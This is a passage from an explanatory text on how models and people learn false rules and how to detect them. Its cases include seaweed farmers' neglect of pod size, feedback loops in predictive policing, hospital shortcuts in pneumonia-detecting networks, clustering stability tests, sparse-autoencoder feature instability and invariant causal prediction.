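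A third, smaller group accepted any such string that began with an opening bracket. These networks could not have been using that rule on ordinary strings, because it would have accepted half of the invalid ones, so no test on ordinary strings would have revealed it. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of input.

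## Evidence from farms, policing and hospitals

Researchers who choose a network's training data can make a false rule easy to learn, so their experiments don't show whether such rules arise when nobody has arranged the data. False rules are harder to find in the field, because someone has to recognize that a rule is false when the people who rely on it don't.

### What seaweed farmers overlooked

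In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. The farmers cut seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, tie them to lines in shallow water and harvest them about five weeks later. They had been doing this for 18 years on average. Nearly all of the 489 farmers in the first survey could say how far apart they set their lines. But 86 per cent could not say how big their pods were, and 87 per cent would not even guess what size was best.

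Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which attention takes effort. A farmer who thinks pod size is unlikely to matter doesn't keep track of it, so he can't connect it with his yields and has no reason to change his mind. A learner in a self-confirming equilibrium lacks the data that would correct her, but this farmer produces such data every season, because he doesn't control the size of his pods and they vary by about a third of their average weight. At harvest he can still see how far apart he planted the pods, but not how big they were.

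To test whether pod size mattered, the researchers ran trials on 117 farmers' plots. Sixty-five of the farmers cut pods as usual, and staff helped them sort the pods by size and plant small, medium and large ones on separate lines. The other 52 plots had pods of set weights, planted 15 or 20 centimetres apart.

In the first group, the median farmer could expect to earn about 7 per cent more by always using his best size instead of his average one. In the second group, which tried a wider range of sizes, the gain was 38 per cent. These gains are forecasts from the trial yields and assume that prices and other farming methods stay the same. The researchers had no data on later incomes. The farmers had much less to learn about spacing, because the better distance for 80 per cent of them was 15 centimetres, which most already used.

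The farmers had watched or helped with the planting, weighing and recording, but a survey after the trial found no detectable change in their pod sizes compared with a control group. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of his own results with the best method marked. About two months later, the farmers' pods were about 7 grams heavier relative to the control group's, on an average of roughly 100 grams. This estimate is imprecise. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and loses that significance when the analysis allows for lasting differences between farmers. The difference between the farmers' responses before and after they got the table is clearer (p = 0.003 or 0.015, depending on the analysis).

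The table may have done more than direct the farmers' attention. It also showed them which size to use, and those who knew it was coming had less reason to work out the answer themselves. Every farmer in the trial got a table, so there is no comparison group to show what they would have done with more time and no table. Still, only about one farmer in ten had said he would change his methods on the advice of the government or a non-governmental organisation, so the farmers probably weren't simply doing as they were told. Poor arithmetic also doesn't easily explain why they did well on spacing but badly on size.

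### One round of the patrol loop

A farmer who ignores pod size still sees his whole harvest. The police see only some crimes, and which ones they see depends partly on where they patrol. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where to patrol next. PredPol, one of the best-known programs, divides a city into squares and forecasts a crime rate for each:

rate = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

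Here μ is the square's usual rate. Each crime recorded at an earlier time tᵢ raises the forecast by θω at first, and the effect then fades at a speed set by ω. Police send extra patrols to the squares with the highest forecasts.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced this process to an urn of coloured balls, with one officer and two areas. Each ball represents a recorded crime. Suppose the urn starts with six balls for area A and four for area B, and a patrol in either area finds a crime one day in ten. One round goes as follows:

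1. The police draw a ball at random and put it back. The officer goes to the area it represents, which is A with probability 0.6.
2. The officer finds a crime there with probability 0.1.
3. If so, the police add a ball for that area. Crimes in the other area go unrecorded.
4. The next day's draw uses the new contents of the urn.

The chance of a new record is 0.06 for A and 0.04 for B. New records therefore split 60 to 40 on average, as the forecast implied, even though the two areas have the same amount of crime. A's share of the patrols eventually settles, but it can do so at any level. From this starting point, B has about a one in four chance of ending up with most of the patrols.

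If the crime rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 and 11 per cent, where patrols in proportion to crime would split about 48 to 52. With rates this close, the number of records would typically have to grow more than ten-billion-fold before the second area's share rose from half to 90 per cent. The shift is much faster if the rates differ more and old records expire. In a simulation of this kind, based on estimated drug use in two parts of Oakland, California, the urn moved over 1,000 days towards sending every patrol to the area with more drug use, even though that area had only 57 per cent of the total.

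Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where the officer is. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area 60 per cent of patrols instead of 57.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If the police spend 90 per cent of their time in area A and the rest in area B, they should ignore 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. When the crime rates are equal, this leaves equal numbers of records from both areas. They acknowledge that the correction may fail if officers or residents notice a larger share of crime in some areas than in others.

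### Forecasts that fit the data they produce

Perdomo and co-authors gave this kind of resting point a general definition in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Write D(θ) for the distribution of the data when people act on model θ, and Risk(θ, D) for the model's average loss on data from D. A model θ\* is performatively stable if

Risk(θ\*, D(θ\*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ\*)) for every model θ

No other model does better on the data that θ\* produces. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares such points to echo chambers, because the data contain no reason to change the model, even if a better one exists.

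Suppose the police send A a share of patrols equal to its forecast share of the records. In the urn with equal crime rates, A then supplies that same share of the records, so every forecast from 0 to 1 is stable. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the correct forecast isn't stable, because the police would send 47.6 per cent of patrols to A, which would then supply only 45.2 per cent of the records.

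A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data its own use produces. A stable model need not be optimal, but an optimal model wouldn't help here. A program that predicts where the next recorded crime will be does best if all the patrols go to one area, because every record then comes from there.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for continually updating a model will converge to performative stability, however the model affects the data. These are the methods whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

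### From simulations to real patrols

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes that the Oakland police had recorded. The police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. Using the police records, the algorithm would have targeted black people at roughly twice the rate of white people. Lum and Isaac then assumed that the police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the data for later forecasts. The forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the places the algorithm had already targeted.

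These results all came from simulation, and The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not involve actual predictions. Critics also objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and that the survey estimates placed drug users at home, though people also use drugs elsewhere. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback occurs whether or not the estimates put drug use in the right places. This is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that extra patrols find extra crime.

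Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, answered with data from a field experiment. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Each day, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a map of 20 target areas from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ detectably between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Arrests inside the target areas were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

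The experiment does not rule out the loop. Analysts who relied on the same records could have had the same bias. The two kinds of map alternated at random within each division, so both drew on the same crime records. Comparing them couldn't show whether those records were drifting. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report, so any loop would probably have been weaker than with drug crime.

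Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured how patrols affected crime records in an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million people. In November 2019, two kinds of burglary were added to the crimes that PredPol used there, which changed the squares that officers saw on their maps. The software kept calculating the old squares, so Jabri could compare them before and after officers stopped seeing them. Sending officers to a square reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares. Weaker evidence suggested that recorded traffic incidents rose.

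Patrols can therefore lower or raise the forecasts that guide later patrols. A patrol that deters burglars lowers the next forecast for that square, which gives police less reason to return. If the software counted traffic incidents, stopping more drivers would raise the forecast.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, comparing PredPol with simpler maps of where crimes had clustered. Patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight simulated settings with PredPol, and in six of the eight with a map based on the last month's crimes, so the problem isn't limited to sophisticated software. When the data included all types of crime, PredPol's patrols mostly drifted towards white neighbourhoods. Unlike in the urn, racial inequality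 sometimes shrank for a while, because crime moved and residents reported it in new places. The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes, so it can't show how far patrols strayed from the true pattern of crime.

Police software can also score people instead of places. Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, investigated Avon and Somerset Police in England, which had created at least 23 models. The auditing firm Eticas reviewed performance data for 13 of them and found that most wrongly flagged a high proportion of people. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten people flagged by a burglary model went on to offend, though the force says it never deployed the model. In 2025 figures for a model the force does use, one in four people flagged as likely offenders did not offend, and the model missed two thirds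 of those who did. These figures don't test the patrol loop, and they presumably count only offences the police know about.

The question is still relevant. According to a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the term "predictive policing" has fallen out of favour, but "data-driven policing" remains popular.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

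The hospital example involves no feedback loop. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on images from a third source, in Indiana. They used AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

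A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. The first score was misleadingly high because pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's images and only 1.2 per cent of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would score 0.861. Knowing the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from the same one, and on each hospital's images alone the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where it had trained, although the Indiana score is imprecise because it depends on only 39 cases of pneumonia.

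A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from these two institutions, so the information was available, but this doesn't show that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues drew new training samples in which pneumonia was either equally common at both places or about ten times as common at one of them. Training on the unequal samples raised the score on new images from the same mixture, but not on images from Indiana. This was a controlled experiment, like the one in which Zhang and colleagues linked enlarged hearts to the direction of the beam, although the difference in pneumonia rates between the full collections already existed in the data.

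Networks trained at one institution also scored lower at the other. The NIH network's score fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH. Neither did detectably worse in Indiana. Some patients may be harder to diagnose than others, so a lower score elsewhere doesn't prove that a network learned a shortcut. The patients did differ in age, averaging 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH.

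Researchers who built networks to detect COVID-19 may have created a similar problem when they combined chest x-rays from different places. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published studies took their images of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of x-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou, China. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a network could have separated the groups by age.

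Performance can fall even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a network for detecting COVID-19 scored 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set included patients from almost a year after the first ended. The patients, the disease and the way staff took the images could all have changed, so we can't tell from the lower score alone what rule the network had learned.

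### Where the right answer comes from

Unlike a short experiment, field evidence can show that an error survives years of practice among people whose income depends on getting things right. But researchers can call a rule false only if they have a better alternative to compare it with. Hanna and colleagues could find one because a pod takes five weeks to grow and can then be weighed. Even so, their trials identify only the best of the pod sizes they tried, under the conditions at the time.

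The X-ray networks were judged against labels taken from radiologists' reports. Software extracted the diagnoses from the Mount Sinai and NIH reports, while people extracted them from the Indiana reports. A network that matched these labels perfectly would repeat any mistakes the radiologists made. Some of the differences between institutions may also come from the labelling.

Nobody has a complete list of the crimes in Oakland, and the police can't get one by studying their own records more carefully. They could learn more by sending some patrols to places chosen at random. In the urn model with equal crime rates, this would eventually reveal that the two areas had the same rate. But each random patrol would leave one fewer for the places where the police expect the most crime.

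## Tests that repeat the learning

Researchers who have no right answers to check a rule against can still repeat the learning, with new samples or different random starts, and see whether they get the same result. This test can expose errors that depend on chance. For example, comparing several groups of farmers prone to cascades would show that agreement within each group was weak evidence that the group was right. But the test cannot expose an error that every repetition shares, such as one caused by a scale that always reads too high.

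Researchers rely on the test most in clustering, which means sorting cases into groups without being told what the groups are. For example, they use clustering to look for types of tumour in records of gene activity, or types of student in records of how people study.

### Measuring instability

Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defines the instability of a clustering algorithm as the expected distance between its clusterings of two samples:

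Instab(K, n) = E[d(C(S), C(S′))]

Here K is the number of clusters the researcher asks for, S and S′ are independent samples of n points from the same source, and C(S) is the algorithm's clustering of S. The distance d is the share of points on which the two clusterings disagree, after matching their labels to make that share as small as possible, since the labels are arbitrary. To compare clusterings of different samples, a researcher can assign each point in one sample to the nearest cluster centre from the other.

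She usually has only one data set, so in practice she proceeds as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the data, for instance by leaving out a random fifth of the points or adding noise.
2. Cluster each copy into K clusters.
3. Average the distance between the resulting clusterings.
4. Repeat for other values of K, and choose the K with the lowest instability.

The idea is that the wrong number of clusters forces arbitrary choices. If the data form four groups at the corners of a square, an algorithm that has to make two clusters might pair the groups horizontally in one sample and vertically in the next. If it has to make five, it must split one of the groups, and which one may depend on the sample. It would keep finding the same clusters only if it had to make four.

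### Three groups on a line

Most of the theory concerns K-means, an algorithm that looks for the K centres with the smallest value of

Q = the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre

and assigns every point to its nearest centre. Suppose the data form three tight groups of equal size on a line, at 0, 1 and 5, and a researcher asks for two clusters. If the algorithm joins the groups at 0 and 1, the centres are at 0.5 and 5, and Q is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.17. If it joins the groups at 1 and 5, the centres are at 0 and 3, and Q is (0 + 4 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.67. Samples of any reasonable size don't differ enough to close this gap, so the best split is always the first one. Instability is practically zero, although two is the wrong number.

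Now suppose the third group is at 2 instead of 5. Joining 0 and 1 gives the same Q as joining 1 and 2. In a real sample the groups will differ slightly in size, and the best split joins the middle group to the smaller outer group. Two fresh samples therefore give different splits half the time, and those splits differ on the middle third of the points. The instability is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

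Two is wrong in both cases, and the only difference is the tie. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved in 2006 that this holds generally for an idealised algorithm that always finds the best clustering of its sample. As the sample grows:

- if Q, calculated for the source as a whole, has one best solution, instability approaches zero;
- if Q has several best solutions, instability stays above zero.

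The first part holds because the centres found in any large sample lie close to the single best set of centres. The centres from two large samples are therefore close to each other, and the two clusterings disagree on few points. This argument applies whether or not K is the right number of clusters.

Exact ties require symmetry, which real data rarely have. If the third group moves from 2 to 2.1, the tie disappears, and fewer than one in 100 samples of 300 points will give the other split. With enough data, the idealised algorithm is therefore stable for almost any K, a conclusion that von Luxburg calls "distressing".

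A researcher with one data set may not notice a tie. Suppose her 300 points include 110 at 0, 100 at 1 and 90 at 2, which is an ordinary amount of imbalance. If she makes altered copies of the data, each leaving out a random fifth of the points, most of the imbalance remains and more than 99 per cent of the copies give the same split. A colleague who collected 300 new points would get the other split half the time.

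### Detecting too many clusters

Shamir and Tishby (2010), in *Stability and Model Selection in K-Means Clustering*, replied that stability remains informative in large samples if one looks at how fast instability shrinks. They multiplied instability by √n and derived the limit, which can differ between values of K even when instability itself always approaches zero.

For example, suppose points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no groups, and a researcher asks for two clusters. The best boundary is at 0.5, but the estimated boundary shifts a little from sample to sample, so the boundaries from two samples of n points classify roughly 0.33/√n of the points differently. That is 3.3 per cent with 100 points and 0.33 per cent with 10,000, but multiplying by √n gives 0.33 in both cases. If the data form two tight groups instead, the boundary lies in the empty space between them. Small shifts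 there don't move any points from one cluster to the other, so the rescaled instability is zero.

An algorithm that has to make too many clusters must draw a boundary through a real group, where many points can change sides. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that the share of points in a narrow strip around the boundaries limits instability, so high instability means that many points lie near a boundary. But a boundary through a dense region can still be stable if the centres vary only in a direction parallel to it, although von Luxburg considers such cases rather artificial.

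Often only a few points are uncertain. *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering* (2026) proves that points deep inside clusters can be certified as correctly recovered even when an algorithm finds only a nearly optimal solution. The doubtful points are then limited to a narrow region between clusters.

Real algorithms provide another reason to expect instability when K is too large. K-means starts with K provisional centres, often random data points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It can stop at a solution that is not the best. In 2009 von Luxburg, Bubeck and Meila studied k-means on data that form two well-separated bell-shaped groups. If the algorithm has to make three clusters and starts with at least one centre in each group, it splits one group or the other, each about half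 the time. For groups of equal size, the instability is about a quarter, however much data there is. If it has to make two clusters and starts with one centre in each group, it nearly always finds the right ones.

Running K-means from random starts doesn't reliably show that K is too small. With three groups at 0, 1 and 5 and K set to 2, K-means reaches the same split from every start. If the third group is at 2.5 instead, joining 0 and 1 is still the best split, but K-means started from two random data points joins 1 and 2.5 about a third of the time. Whether the test reveals that there should be three clusters therefore depends on the distances between the groups.

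In *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020) point out that practitioners usually run K-means from many starts and keep the best result. This sensible practice brings the algorithm closer to the idealised one and so removes most of the instability from random starts. With the third group at 2.5, ten random starts would all miss the best split only about twice in 100,000 attempts.

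They propose a second requirement in addition to stability, that no cluster should contain a stable split of its own. Their score is the stability of the whole clustering minus the average stability of further splits inside its clusters. With groups at 0, 1 and 5, the cluster that joins 0 and 1 splits the same way every time, which lowers the score for two clusters. To test stability, they add noise to the points instead of leaving some out, because leaving points out has little effect in large data sets. But enough noise would merge the groups at 0 and 1. The level of noise therefore partly determines what counts as a cluster, so they try a range of levels.

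### Comparison with structureless data

Instability tends to rise with K even when the data contain no clusters, so comparing raw scores favours small values of K. The usual correction is to run the same algorithm on data without cluster structure, then either divide the real data's instability by the instability of those data or test whether the real data are significantly more stable. Researchers can make such data by shuffling each measurement separately. In a table of people's heights and weights, this would keep every height and weight but pair them at random.

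The comparison has to use the same algorithm, because an algorithm can produce stable clusters even when the data has no groups. With 10,000 evenly spread points, K-means gives more than 99 per cent of them the same label in two samples. If points were assigned to two clusters at random, a point would keep the same label only half the time, so comparing K-means with random labels would wrongly suggest that it had found real groups.

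Clusters can be more stable in the real data than in a shuffled version even when the data contain no groups. Suppose height and weight, measured on comparable scales, rise together and form a single long, bell-shaped cloud. K-means with two clusters will always cut this cloud across its length. Shuffling makes the cloud round, so the best cut can run in any direction, and the cuts from two fresh samples group a quarter of the points differently on average. The real data give much more stable clusters only because height and weight are related.

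Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* that many methods for finding patterns have no standard structureless case to compare with. They also distinguish stability from generalisability, which is how well a finding holds for new observations. To test generalisability, a researcher can cluster two parts of the data separately, train a classifier on the labels from the first part, and check whether it predicts the labels in the second. The two clusters at 0, 1 and 5 would also pass this test, because the same split appears in both parts.

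### Replicable clusters and breast cancer

In *ERICA*, Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani (2026) call replicability necessary but not sufficient. Their method clusters a random 80 per cent of the data, assigns the remaining points to the resulting clusters, and does this 200 times. Each point is left out about 40 times, and its score is the share of those times it lands in its most common cluster. The method averages the scores within each cluster and then across clusters. With K clusters, random assignment would give 1/K.

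They first tried it on artificial data with a known answer. One set had 10,000 points in four groups, with the centres evenly spaced along a line. K-means produced these scores:

| Number of clusters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.816 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.696 |

Two clusters get the highest score, although two is the wrong number. With two, the best solution joins the groups into neighbouring pairs, which can be done in only one way. With three, the algorithm has to join one pair of neighbours and keep the other groups separate, and the three possible pairs are equally close. The low score for three therefore probably comes from a tie, like the one between the groups at 0, 1 and 2.

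Sorooshyari and colleagues avoid choosing two clusters by taking the largest number of clusters that scores at least as high as the number just below it. This gives four here, but only because three scored low. If the groups had been unevenly spaced, three clusters could have scored higher than 0.994, and the rule would have excluded the right answer. In another artificial set, with only 100 points and more noise, the rule gave two clusters, with a score of 0.992, when there were four.

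Sorooshyari and colleagues then examined three sets of gene measurements from breast tumours. Influential earlier studies had used clustering to establish four molecular subtypes of breast cancer. They applied three clustering algorithms to each set, once with all 22,283 gene measurements and once with only three. The number of clusters chosen ranged from two to eight, but was not four in any of the 18 combinations. When they asked K-means for four clusters in one of the full sets, the most replicable cluster scored only 0.49 for replicability, compared with 0.25 for random assignment.

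Low scores are more informative than high ones in this test. Any two of the 80 per cent samples share most of their points, so a result that doesn't recur among them is unlikely to recur in new patients. But the four subtypes could still be real despite low scores. The algorithms may be poorly suited to the data, and doctors could distinguish the subtypes by other evidence, such as how the disease progresses.

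### What algorithmic stability guarantees

Stability supports a stronger conclusion when the learner's task is prediction and the researcher can measure its errors. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, ask how much a learner's loss on a training case changes if it learns without that case. For a sample S of m cases z₁ to zₘ, one of their measures is

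s(m) = the average over i of E|f(A(S without zᵢ), zᵢ) − f(A(S), zᵢ)|

Here A(S) is the rule that the learner forms from S, and f(h, z) is the loss of rule h on case z. They prove that a stable learner with nearly the smallest possible training error will do almost as well on new cases as the best rule available to it. On average, its extra loss is at most

3e + s(m + 1) + 2B/(m + 1)

where e is how far its training error exceeds the minimum on average, and B is the largest possible loss. For a learner that minimises training error exactly on 999 cases, with B = 1 and s = 0.01, the extra loss is at most 0.012.

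The guarantee requires both stability and low training error. A learner with a constant output is perfectly stable, but its training error may be very high. A learner that memorises the training answers and guesses the rest has no training error, but it isn't stable, because leaving a case out of training turns its correct answer for that case into a guess.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove a converse. If some method can approach the best available rule at a guaranteed rate, whatever the source of the data, then there is a method that does so while being stable on average and nearly minimising training error. But a learner can succeed on one particular source without being stable.

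The theorem applies only when new cases come from the same source as the training data. It covers success like the chest X-ray network's on images that kept the link between disease and projection, but not performance on images that break the link.

The guarantee also applies to the learner's loss, not its rule. With groups at 0, 1 and 2, two samples often give different splits, but both splits have an average squared distance of 0.17 on new points.

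### Equal scores, different behaviour

A similar problem arises when neural networks with equal test scores have learned different rules. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and co-authors called this underspecification. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starts. The classifiers scored almost the same on ordinary photographs but differed much more on blurred or otherwise degraded ones.

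The networks that classified strings of brackets are an extreme example. Those that had learned different rules gave the same answers on nearly all ordinary strings but opposite answers on strings where the rules differed.

Retraining can reveal underspecification if the researcher compares the networks on cases where their rules might differ. If networks disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is harder to interpret. If one network in ten learns a different rule, five networks will all learn the common rule 59 per cent of the time. A researcher would need 29 networks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the rarer rule.

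More repetitions also won't help if there is no rare rule to find. In one of Qin and colleagues' experiments, all 50 grammar models missed the rule that English uses, so training more would probably not have revealed the error.

### Features inside a network

Some researchers try to explain networks by finding features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied SynFlowNet, a network that designs drug-like molecules by choosing ingredients and chemical reactions step by step. SynFlowNet represents each molecule by 256 numbers. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express these numbers as a combination of 1,024 features, about 64 of which are active for a typical molecule. In one run, separate features responded almost only to molecules containing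 iodine, chlorine, bromine or fluorine.

Most of these features did not recur when the researchers trained the autoencoder again from other random starts. They matched each feature to the most similar one in another run, scoring similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The average best match was 0.237, barely above the 0.214 for random features. Only 2.7 per cent of features, or about 28 of the 1,024, had a match above 0.5, which no random pair reached. Yet every run reproduced the original 256 numbers with very little error, so many different sets of features can describe the same network about equally well.

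A S and colleagues retrained only the autoencoder, using stored numbers from one version of SynFlowNet that no longer exists. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether SynFlowNet itself would learn something different if someone retrained it.

They also compared SynFlowNet with an untrained network of the same design, which serves much the same purpose as structureless data in clustering. A simple formula explained 58.6 per cent of the variation in the molecules' drug-likeness scores when it used the trained network's numbers, and 58.1 per cent when it used the untrained network's. The results for the ten other chemical properties were similarly close. SynFlowNet clearly learned something from training, because it can design good molecules and the untrained network can't, but these properties can be read from the numbers mainly because of the network's design and the way it receives molecules.

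A recurring feature could have the same origin. The researchers have not yet tested whether an autoencoder would also find separate features for iodine and chlorine in the untrained network.

### Student types that recur

Clusters can also recur without meaning what researchers hope they mean. In *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery*, Lyu, Li and Yang (2026) analysed about 5,000 active users of a program for practising the TOEIC, an English test. They described each student by nine measures, such as how often the student watched videos or revised answers. K-means gave five clusters. There was one each for students who mostly read, watched videos, revised their answers or went straight to the problems, and the fifth, with 65 per cent of the students, was close to the average.

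The clusters were highly repeatable. When the researchers clustered random samples of 80 per cent of the students, agreement with the original clusters was 0.984 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. This figure comes from only three repetitions, but the lowest was 0.965.

Lyu and colleagues got a very different result when they repeated the analysis using only the first half of each student's answers. The new clusters agreed with the original ones at just 0.253. Shorter records are noisier, which may explain part of the difference, but a student's cluster evidently depends a good deal on which part of the record is used. Leaving out some students could not have revealed this, because the remaining students' records stayed the same.

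The researchers then tested whether clusters from the first half predicted what students did in the second. The clusters explained 10.6 per cent of the variation in how consistently students stayed active, and 2.1 per cent of the variation in how many questions they completed. They explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in accuracy on questions that students answered without help at the first attempt, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.093). A teacher could use the clusters to guess who might stop practising, but would learn little from them about who knew more English.

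The accuracy measure was rough because it covered only each student's last 20 such questions. A student who could answer 65 per cent of questions correctly would typically score about 11 percentage points above or below that by luck, so a weak link with the clusters could have gone unnoticed. But clusters from a separate model, trained to predict which questions students would get right, explained 1.7 per cent of the variation in the same measure, nearly six times as much as the original clusters. The two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common, with an agreement of 0.007.

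## Tests that change the conditions

A test can distinguish two rules only on cases where they give different answers. In the chest X-rays that Zhang and colleagues used to train their network, enlarged hearts always appeared with the same projection. If they had retrained it many times on the same kind of images, the results would have looked the same whether it had learned to recognise enlarged hearts or the projection.

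Only some changes of conditions are useful tests. Pushing a barometer's needle by hand will show whether the needle causes the weather, but carrying the barometer to another town won't, because the needle will follow the air pressure there too.

### Looking for relations that stay the same

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method. A researcher wants to know which of several measured variables are direct causes of an outcome Y. She has data from two or more environments, which are sets of conditions such as different hospitals, periods or experimental settings. If she predicts Y from all its direct causes, the relation should stay the same when other things change. She proceeds as follows:

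1. List every subset of the variables, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, find the best linear prediction of Y in each environment, and test whether the coefficients and the typical size of the errors are the same everywhere.
3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Report only the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

If each test wrongly rejects a subset at most 5 per cent of the time, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every variable the analyst reports is a direct cause. This is because she reports only the variables that belong to every subset that passes. The set of true causes passes at least 95 per cent of the time, and when it does, every reported variable must belong to it.

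The guarantee assumes that

Y = μ + Σ γₖXₖ + ε

where the sum runs over the direct causes. The constant μ, the coefficients γₖ and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same in every environment, and the noise must be independent of the causes. This normally holds if nothing that differs between environments acts on Y directly, and no unmeasured variable affects both Y and its causes. The other variables may change in any way, and the researcher doesn't need to know what changed.

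### An effect that predicts better than the cause

Suppose that X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. For example, X₁ could be rainfall, Y the level of a river and X₂ the reading of a gauge, all measured from their averages:

- X₁ has variance 1;
- Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 1;
- X₂ is Y plus noise, with variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second.

The slope of the best linear prediction is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor. The variance of Y and its covariance with X₂ are both 2. Predicting Y from X₂ therefore gives a slope of 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 in the first environment and 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3 in the second. Predicting Y from X₁ gives a slope of 1 in both environments.

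In the first environment, the gauge explains two thirds of the variation in the river's level, and rainfall explains only half. Someone who kept collecting new samples there would get a slope ever closer to 2/3, and the gauge would keep predicting better than rainfall. The gauge rule is a good way to estimate the river's level under those conditions, but it fails in the second environment, where the gauge is noisier. A slope of 2/3 there gives an average squared error of 2, no better than always guessing the average level. The rainfall rule has an error of 1 in both environments.

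With these two environments, the method rejects the gauge as a cause but doesn't confirm rainfall. The river's level has the same average and variance in both environments, so the empty set, which predicts the average every time, passes as well. No variable belongs to the empty set, so the method reports nothing. As Peters and colleagues point out, changing an effect of Y can only rule out that effect. To identify rainfall as a cause, the researcher needs an environment where rainfall changes. This table compares the first environment with two possible alternatives:

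| Variables used to predict Y | Gauge noise rises to 4 | Variance of rainfall rises to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Fails |
| X₁ | Passes | Passes |
| X₂ | Fails | Fails |
| X₁ and X₂ | Fails | Passes |

When rainfall changes, X₁ belongs to both subsets that pass, so the method reports it.

The researcher can change several variables at once. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models with bell-shaped noise and unlimited data, two environments are enough if the second disturbs every variable except Y by independent random amounts. If the gauge noise and the variance of rainfall both rose to 4, only X₁ would pass.

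### When the environments mislead

A researcher with only one environment learns nothing from this method, because the empty set of predictors always passes the test. Having several similar environments helps little. When the evidence is weak, the method usually misses causes rather than reporting false ones.

Changes that act on Y directly can also keep the method from identifying any causes. If a dam upstream raised the river by 3 in the second environment, whatever the rainfall, all four subsets would fail. In a stranger case, if Y became −X₁ plus noise, the distribution of Y would stay the same, so X₂ would keep its slope of 2/3 while the slope for X₁ went from 1 to −1. The method would still identify no causes, because the empty set would pass. But a researcher who looked for the variable with the steadiest slope would pick the gauge, which is an effect of Y, over rainfall, which is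 its cause.

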